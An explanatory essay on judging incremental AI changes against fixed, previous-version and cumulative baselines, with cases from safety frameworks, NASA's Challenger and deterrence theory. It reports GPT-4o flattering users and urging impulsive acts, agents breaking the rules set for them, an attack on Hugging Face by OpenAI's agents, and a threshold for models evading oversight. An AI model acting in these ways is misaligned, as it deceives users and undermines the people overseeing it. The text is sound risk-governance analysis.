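# Judging incremental AI changes: fixed baselines, previous versions and the cumulative trajectory

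## What can a change to an AI system be compared with?

AI developers change their systems in steps. A company releases a new version of a model, connects it to a new tool, opens it to more customers, loosens a filter, or rewrites the policy that governs all of these. Before a step goes ahead, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, which requires comparing it with something. The obvious choice is the version already in use. A reviewer can also compare it with a fixed point in the past, or consider all the changes since that point. These comparisons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same step, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

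### What developers change

An increment is one change that a developer submits for review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, lists model updates, retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the software around a model. Any of these can change the risk, so evidence from the old version may no longer hold for the new one.

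The most familiar kind of change is a new model version with different capabilities, and it can be less safe than the version it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, measuring how often each model broke the rules set for it. The rate fell in five of the nine successors and rose in four. Grok's rate rose by 22.8 percentage points and GPT's by 14.9, both too much for sampling error to explain.

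A change of access alters who can use a model and how, but not the model itself. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes, and offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's servers.

Safeguards also change, sometimes becoming stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 under tighter protections, called ASL-3, while it was still determining whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework, its published policy on safeguards, requires stronger protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to show how hard it is for a company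 to assess even its own model.

The framework itself can also change. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings of such policies. One clause used to rule out external release of any model that reached the "high" risk level. The later version allows deployment once the developer has put mitigations in place and validated that they reduce the risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower.

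Developers often plan a series of increments in advance. In staged deployment a developer widens access bit by bit, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts its safeguards before going further. Beta tests and gated access for a small group are typical early stages, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a scale, due to the researcher Solaiman, that runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable weights and full openness. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run it.)

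Some stages are harder to undo than others. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can monitor users and revoke their access. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) relies on measures that take effect before release or keep working afterwards. The developer cannot reverse the move from API to download, even though it may look like a modest step because the model is the same.

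### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the definition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts. Absolute risk is the total that a system poses. Marginal risk is the amount it adds compared with a stated baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, write it as a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{MR} = R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

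A positive result means the change added risk, and a negative one means it reduced risk. Their $R$ is a list of quantities, including reliability, security, fairness and privacy, so a new version can improve on some and get worse on others. They rank one system above another only if it does no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither ranks above the other, they call the two incomparable.

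Some industries set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can put a figure like that on a frontier AI model. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating them, so Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. Everyday harms are also hard to measure, though less so. Chen and colleagues point out that the correct answer needed to score a system may be unknowable, years away, too expensive to establish, or available only to an organisation that would rather not collect it.

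Researchers can often estimate the difference an AI system makes even when they can't estimate the total risk. In an uplift study, for instance, they give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. They learn what the model contributed without estimating how likely a disaster is.

Measuring only the risk that a change adds does not show how dangerous the situation was to begin with. If the baseline risk is high and the total is slightly higher, the difference is still small. Chen and colleagues stress that a system people have accepted for years is not free of risk. Often it counts as acceptable because nothing has gone badly wrong yet, or because there was no better alternative.

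The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because others are building them too. One reply argued that the excuse cannot hide much of the risk, because with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be just three to ten times smaller than the total. The answer in *marginal risk is bs* was an example with three developers, each carrying an independent 80 percent probability. If that is each developer's probability of causing the same catastrophe, the three together make it 99.2 percent likely. Without one of them, it is still 96 percent likely, so each developer can put its marginal risk at 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

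The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that risk managers should estimate the total risk an approach poses to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. Total risk is the right quantity to care about, but asking for an estimate doesn't make it measurable. In practice most reviewers will keep working with differences in risk, so their judgments will depend heavily on the baseline they use.

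### The possible reference points

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for frontier AI: human performance on a given task, the state of the world at an earlier date (such as the models available in 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Chen and colleagues add the option of having no system.

These reference points differ in how much they change over time. A past date is a fixed baseline, the same for every review. The company's previous model is a rolling baseline, because each newly approved version becomes the standard for the next. A competitor's model also changes, on a schedule the reviewing company does not control, and a careless competitor can shift this baseline a long way in a day. Human performance is steadier, provided the people in the comparison work without the latest AI tools.

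*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, roughly the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use. Published definitions do little to resolve this. Williams and colleagues leave the baseline open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond existing models and other technologies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, goes further and treats marginal assessment as the opposite of a static historical standard. "The marginal risk is low" can therefore mean that a model adds little risk compared with the technology of 2023 or compared with models released last month, so the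 phrase is of little use without a stated baseline.

### Three ways of reviewing an increment

In step review, the reviewer judges a change only by how the new version differs from the one it replaces. This method is good at finding sudden damage and tracing it to a cause, since little else has changed between the two versions. The benchmark comparison revealed the regressions in Grok and GPT this way.

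*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple measure for the purpose. Take a set of test requests and record what each of two consecutive versions does with them: answer, abstain, pass the request to a human, or authorise an action. The drift between the versions is the probability that they choose differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$. If 3 requests in 100 come out differently, the drift is 0.03. Drift is not necessarily a failure, because the new outcomes may be better, but the reviewer can use it to find which requests to inspect. The measure does not detect when a worse answer replaces a good one, since both count as answers, and *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

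Comparing each version only with the one before it also cannot show cumulative drift, the total change since a reference point. Suppose ten updates in a row each show a drift of 0.03. The tenth version may behave exactly like the original, if later updates reversed earlier ones, or it may differ on as many as 30 requests in 100.

Fixed-baseline review compares every version with the same reference point, so a hundred tiny steps and one big one get the same verdict if they end at the same place. But the reference becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard from 2023 ignores how threats have changed since, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it could hold back a developer whose rivals work with weaker safeguards. Developers will eventually want a newer reference, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026)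 warns that switching can allow cumulative drift again unless someone tests the new reference directly against the old one.

Comparing a system with a fixed baseline has a weakness too, because it doesn't show how quickly the system changed. A system that took five years to rise to just under the limit looks the same as one that took two months, although the second leaves far less time to prepare for what comes next.

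In a trajectory review, the reviewer assesses the sum, direction and rate of all changes since a fixed reference point, including the latest increment. This requires access to the versions in between. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a study of systems that revise themselves, likewise says that looking only at the final update is not enough to identify cumulative harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests recording measures along the way, such as the time to the first critical failure, the cumulative number of violations, and whether the system recovered.

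Such a record needs consistent tests and pass criteria. If either changes partway through, a shift in the trend may come from the evaluation rather than the system, a problem that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists as evaluator drift. The reviewer also has to choose whether to measure change per month or per step. If a developer keeps its steps the same size but releases them twice as often, the rate per month doubles while the rate per step stays the same.

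### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer could sum up a system's risk in a single score that starts at 0. No step may add more than 3, and the total may not exceed 10. The developer proposes a series of steps that each add 2.

For trajectory review, the reviewer also needs a rule for looking ahead. A simple one is to add three times the average step so far to the current total, and warn if the result is above 10.

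| Step | Change | Total | Step review | Fixed-baseline review | Trajectory review: projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | pass | pass | 8 |
| 2 | +2 | 4 | pass | pass | 10 |
| 3 | +2 | 6 | pass | pass | 12, warning |
| 4 | +2 | 8 | pass | pass | 14, warning |
| 5 | +2 | 10 | pass | pass | 16, warning |
| 6 | +2 | 12 | pass | stop | limit already crossed |

Under step review, every step passes, and further steps would keep passing indefinitely, because each 2-point change is below the limit of 3. Under fixed-baseline review, the first five steps pass and the sixth fails. That result is correct, but the review gives no warning at step five, when the system is still within the rules but has no room left. A trajectory reviewer has reason for concern after step three, when 4 points remain and there is still time to ask the developer what it plans to do next.

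Step review is still useful. If the developer had started with a single jump of 9, the comparison with the fixed baseline would have allowed it, since 9 is below 10, but the limit on single steps would have stopped it.

If the fourth and fifth steps each subtract 1 instead of adding 2, perhaps because the developer repaired a safeguard, the totals are 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4, and in this example they then stay at 4. The projection drops to 8.75 after step four and the warning ends. The score never rose above 6, so the warning at step three was a false alarm, and any delay it caused had no benefit.

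At step three the two histories are identical, so the reviewer cannot tell from the numbers 2, 4 and 6 which one she is in. She would need information that is not in the score, for instance that the developer had already scheduled two repairs.

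## How do small, defensible steps add up without a decisive response?

Reviewers often have no running total of the effects of successive changes. A change may be too small to measure, or its harm may appear only in combination with another change. Even when the trend is clear, stopping it may be more disruptive than the latest step seems to justify. All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

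### Steps too small to notice

Small harms add up most simply when every change does the same kind of damage, but they can also multiply. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests, and each of ten updates raises that rate by a tenth, so that it ends at about 2.6 in 100. If the company also widens access by a tenth with every update, and harmful requests grow in step with use, the number that get through ends at 6.7 times what it was. The filter team and the access team each see ten increases of 10 percent, and nobody sees the 6.7-fold increase unless someone multiplies the two teams' totals.

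Tests can miss small deteriorations. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of cases and an update raises this to 5.5 percent. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000 requests. Chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 1 percentage point, twice the real change, so a standard significance test would detect the deterioration only about 7 times in 100. To detect it 8 times in 10, the developer would need about 31,000 requests for each version.

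After ten such updates, the model breaks the rule in 10 percent of cases. A developer who compares the tenth version with the original, using 1,000 requests for each, will detect the difference about 99 times in 100. So ten consecutive findings of "no significant difference from the previous version" are weak evidence that nothing has changed. Medical statisticians worry about a related problem called bio-creep, in which each newly approved treatment in a series is slightly worse than the one before.

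### Changes that combine badly: the GPT-4o update

Some changes look harmless one at a time but cause trouble together. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

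OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for release. During the reinforcement learning part of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

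Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 with any one new signal added, and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A tester who added each signal separately would see the candid answer score higher every time.

OpenAI's early assessment is only that each change "may have played a part", and neither of its two accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one by one. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

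OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of everyone else, the users who got it seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They worried mainly about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

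OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

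In this case, OpenAI tested the model with the changes combined, but it had no test for the problem that emerged. A comparison with a version from a year earlier would have missed the problem for the same reason.

### When the standard moves with practice

With a rolling baseline, each approved version becomes the new point of comparison, so later reviews don't count the losses already accepted. This can happen through a formal rule or through habit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the habit in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

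Engineers had known about trouble with the joints for years. The design did not allow for any gas damage to the rings, but they found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the rings had enough margin to do their job, and NASA kept flying. When damage appeared again, the earlier decision served as a precedent. When worse damage appeared, the engineers did new calculations and widened the range they considered acceptable, and every safe return seemed to confirm that they were right.

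Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and doing so led to the result. She rejected the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, partly because it was hard to reconcile with the risks the same engineers had accepted on earlier flights, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

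Nobody in this history was trying to weaken a safety standard, so a reviewer who looked only for bad intentions would have missed the change. But Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Engineers routinely accept anomalies, often correctly, and those decisions don't lead to public inquiries. Her study therefore shows how a standard can weaken, but not how often that ends badly. A company can shift its own standard in a similar way by rewriting its safety policy to match what it already does.

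### No obvious place to stop

Keeping a full record of the changes doesn't solve the problem if nobody has decided how much is too much. The philosopher Warren Quinn made this point in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never go back down.

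Each move looks like a good deal, because he gets the money and feels no difference. At the upper settings, though, he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

In Quinn's version, the man can try all the settings every week before he decides, so he always knows how his current setting compares with 0 and with the higher ones. He has the information he needs but no reason to stop at one particular setting. Quinn's answer is that he should choose a sensible stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even though the next step will look just as attractive when he gets there as all the others did. The exact number will be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody could explain why 200 is right and 201 is wrong, but if he refuses to choose for that reason, he will end up at 1,000.

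He has to decide based on what he can feel, even though the steps may not all be painless. If setting 0 is painless and setting 1,000 is agony, the pain must come in somewhere. Perhaps he fails to notice small increases, much as a test with 1,000 requests fails to detect a change of half a percentage point.

Safety frameworks use capability thresholds as stopping points chosen in advance, but these can also turn out to be unclear. Anthropic found the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell from the available tests whether they had passed it. In biology, for instance, its models now pass most of the quick and easy tests. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading the rest of the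 industry to act.

### Salami tactics and the cost of responding

People who want to get past a limit can also exploit its vagueness through salami tactics. The name comes from a boast by the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi that he had cut away his rivals slice by slice. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the method as repeatedly using limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. In a fait accompli, one side makes a change without the other's consent, and the other must accept it or try to reverse it.

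In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling suspects that a child invented the tactic of advancing by small steps. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

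Schelling thinks most commitments are vulnerable to small violations. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so there is some level of trespass below which the commitment does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is. An intruder can test it with a small trespass, which he can call a mistake if he meets resistance and use as a precedent if he doesn't. *Credible Commitments* describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in which no step is clearly the start of an invasion. The Soviet Union moves in a division to keep order after a border clash, then closes the road to the city, then offers to supply the inhabitants.

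Simple numbers show why the defender keeps giving in. Suppose each step does harm of 1, a response costs the defender 5, and ten steps are coming. How much a response is worth depends on which harm it can undo or prevent:

| At step | Latest step only | Latest step and all later ones | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

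If the defender considers only the latest step, responding is never worthwhile, because she would lose 5 to save 1. She gives in ten times, each time for a good reason, and loses 10 in total.

Now suppose that a response cancels the latest step and ends the series, but cannot repair earlier harm. Responding is worthwhile up to step five, breaks even at step six, and is a waste after that. The best time to respond is therefore the first step, when the defender has the least reason to believe that nine more will follow. If she puts the chance of those nine at *q*, and otherwise expects no more steps, a response is worth 1 + 9*q*. Responding then is worthwhile only if this exceeds 5, which requires *q* to be above 4/9, or about 44 percent.

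If she can undo everything so far, she has less need to predict the future. From step six onwards, undoing the past harm is enough to justify a response, and by then she has seen six steps.

Maass puts the defender's decision into a formula. She should give in when

$$r > v\,(i + x)$$

where $r$ is the cost of a response, $v$ the chance that it reverses the step, $i$ the loss from the step itself, and $x$ the further losses she expects if she does nothing. In the example $r$ is 5 and $i$ is 1. If a response is sure to work and she expects no more steps, the right-hand side is 1 and she gives in. If she expects nine more, it is 10 and she responds. If a response has only a 40 percent chance of working, it drops to 4 and she gives in again, even though she sees the whole series coming. An aggressor therefore does well to make each step hard to reverse and to insist that it is the last.

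The steps may also weaken the defender. The political scientist James Fearon modelled a conflict between two states in which the territory each holds now determines its odds in a later war. One state repeatedly takes as much territory as it chooses, and the other can accept the loss or fight. When both act rationally, the result looks like salami tactics.

Promising a response in advance changes the aggressor's calculation. Suppose he gains 1 from a step that goes unanswered and loses 3 if the defender responds. He will hold back if he thinks the chance of a response is above 25 percent, and the defender then avoids the loss of 5 from responding. If he thinks an unanswered first step will let him take all ten, he stands to gain 10 and will hold back only if he thinks the chance of a response is above 77 percent.

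He may take the step anyway. The defender must then give up 5 to respond to a harm of 1, and both of them know she would rather not. Schelling saw the same weakness in threats of nuclear war over minor offences, since the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and offer "one more chance". Schelling discusses ways to make such a threat believable. The defender can leave herself no choice but to respond, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. She can stake her reputation on responding, which becomes the better option if backing down would lose her more than 4 in credibility elsewhere. She can also respond now and then without warning, so that no small trespass is completely safe.

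Maass has more faith in making each step hard to carry out and in keeping low-cost responses such as sanctions ready. If a response cost 0.5, the defender could answer every step and would hardly need to be believed beforehand.

### Does gradual AI progress leave a clear moment to act?

Since 2025, researchers have debated this question in relation to a proposal for deterrence between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want states to build a stable system of deterrence on it.

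A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, and critics doubt that AI progress will provide one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a country could advance in steps so small that it would always be difficult to say it had crossed the line. AI models already speed up the work of AI researchers, and MIRI expects the speed-up to grow smoothly. A model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to observe. It concedes that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

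Rivals would also have to see how far the other side had progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can't count AI power the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may look at the same developments and disagree about who is ahead.

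Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable line. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help, and that most projections give rivals months or years to act before this produces superintelligence. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example.

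*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) covers arguments on both sides of whether gradual steps can avoid a response. The United States could enlarge its computing capacity and its training runs so gradually that China never saw a sudden change to react to. But deterrence can work even when the limits are unclear. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. Early, limited sabotage could also show the other side which steps will draw a response. Delaney estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless, there is about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks.

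The examples support a narrower claim than Hendrycks and Khoja need. Uncertainty about where the line is seems to deter very large moves, such as an attack on the power grid, but salami tactics consist of small moves, such as Russian flights into NATO airspace, which still happen. If AI capability grows through hundreds of modest training runs, a vague threat may discourage a sudden large advance without preventing the gradual one.

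Regulators dealing with companies have a similar difficulty, though they have less reason to fear retaliation. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* distinguishes cases in which regulators failed to detect a change from cases in which they knew of a risk and acted late or not at all. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that a frightening but limited accident will prompt action on AI in time, as many people hope. If harmful effects become steadily more likely rather than larger, there may be plenty of worrying examples for a presentation but very few that make national headlines.

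*Warning shots* is more hopeful. It suggests that lesser events could be enough to prompt a decisive response, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or open letters from experts. With other risks, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting. If they come to believe that a single AI incident could kill everyone, they have a reason to act before it happens.

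Gradual progress also has the advantage of giving people time to adjust, a point Rendall and colleagues make about a slow arrival of superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* says a plateau followed by faster progress is more dangerous than steady growth, because attention fades during the plateau and there is little time to regain it afterwards. A smooth path may therefore give people the most time to act, even though it offers no obvious moment to do so.

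### The slippery-slope objection

Someone could use this reasoning to oppose almost any change, however harmless, by arguing that a harmful one might follow. Critics call that a slippery-slope argument, and they have several good replies.

Benefits accumulate along with harms. If each of the ten steps did harm of 1 and good of 2, the series would end with a gain of 10. If every step does more good than harm and the effects add up, so does the whole series. Anyone who claims that a series of worthwhile steps had a bad result therefore needs to explain how. Perhaps the tests missed part of the harm, or the changes interacted, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o. Perhaps the company's customers got the benefits while the harm fell on other people, whom nobody consulted.

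Developers can also reverse many steps. OpenAI put its old model back in about a day, and a company that can do that has less reason to worry about where a first step might lead. But nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, and restoring an old model doesn't undo what users did on a flattering model's advice in the meantime.

Many series of small steps end without intervention. If each of ten further steps is 90 percent likely once the one before it has happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 percent. Those who push too far may also alarm the other side. Schelling cites the Soviet build-up in Cuba, which continued in small increments for a long time until the United States would tolerate no more.

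A slippery-slope argument is more convincing when it includes a reason why one step makes the next more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh collected such reasons in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), including people's tendency to let small changes pass. One such reason applied at NASA, where each flight with damaged seals became an argument for accepting the next. The GPT-4o update instead made a second update of the same kind harder to release, because users complained and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy.

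## What do AI developers compare each new release with?

Developers make two comparisons when they prepare a release. To judge how much danger the model adds, the largest companies mostly compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2021. To decide whether the model has changed enough to need a full set of safety tests, developers compare it with a model they have already tested. A fixed baseline does little good if a company rarely decides that a new version needs those tests.

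### The policies in force

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.1 followed in April, with changes that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April.

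OpenAI's policy is older. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026. In August the company announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its new model, Astra.

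### Baselines for dangerous abilities

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It measures that help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

The baseline date makes a large difference. Suppose researchers give a harmless stand-in for such a task to groups of 100 novices. In the group using the tools of 2021, 10 people succeed, compared with 25 using last year's model and 35 using the new one. The new model therefore helps 10 more people than last year's model and 25 more than the 2021 tools. OpenAI's definition uses the larger number.

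A study in 2026 therefore has to recreate the conditions of 2021, which is difficult because ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If the comparison group uses such a search engine and 18 people succeed instead of 10, the measured effect of the new model falls from 25 extra successes to 17, although the model hasn't changed. A developer whose policy sets a fixed baseline can still end up testing against a moving one unless it controls what the comparison group may use.

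Some of OpenAI's definitions don't specify a date for comparison. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The bottlenecks that exist can change from year to year. If one model removes a bottleneck, a reviewer could argue that its successor doesn't remove any, because that bottleneck is already gone.

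The higher "Critical" levels in biology and cybersecurity mostly describe what a model can do, without comparing it with earlier tools. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This ability would count just as much if an earlier model could already do half of it. The standard will still rise somewhat as defences improve, because systems will need stronger protection to count as "well-protected".

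Google organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added protections. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". According to a footnote, "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI, both here and in the other misuse levels.

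Google's baseline excludes generative AI but has no date, so it can include the improvements in laboratory equipment, databases and ordinary software since 2021. OpenAI's wording leaves those improvements out of its baseline. The same model could therefore show a slightly smaller effect under Google's definition.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than its critical levels and cover significant rather than severe harm. One concerns weapons and has the same baseline. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This definition doesn't compare the model with any earlier technology. Lower levels are useful when abilities grow gradually, because they require the company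 to act before a model reaches the critical level.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed risk before safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy described in that report and may no longer use that baseline. The Forum also found that several other companies compared their models with whatever was available at the time. Microsoft considered the uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for a material uplift over other public research and existing tools, and Meta for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.

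| Developer | What it assesses | Reference point | Does the reference move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 | no |
| Google | uplift for misuse | no generative AI | slowly, as other technology improves |
| Anthropic, in 2025 | risk before safeguards | 2023 | no |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, in 2025 | uplift or new outcomes | existing tools or models | yes, whenever somebody releases something better |

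Even when a developer measures danger against a fixed baseline, the protection it gives a model can depend on other models. When OpenAI and Google judge whether their safeguards are sufficient, both also consider which comparable models are already public and how well protected those are. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic can still rely partly on a marginal risk assessment when it decides to go ahead, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must then approve the risk report.

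### Baselines for the speed of AI research

All three companies also watch for AI that speeds up AI research, which they judge by comparing rates of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. A model can reach the Critical level by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The acceleration must last for several months.

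Google has one level for AI progress that accelerates substantially "from historical rates". It has another for a system that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of version 3, describes as compressing two years of progress into one.

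On 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned in documents for its stock-market listing that it might be approaching this threshold. In the 10 November version, it said the threshold should count as met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic's specialists expect as well as acceleration they have observed, so the announcement doesn't mean that a model had already doubled the pace.

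For a threshold like this, the reference period has to stay fixed. If the pace of research rises by half every year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but after two years it is 2.25 times what it was. OpenAI ties its definition to 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 policy named the period from early 2018 to early 2024. Google's term, "historical rates", is less specific. If the company came to count last year's faster pace as historical, progress could accelerate for a long time without looking unusual.

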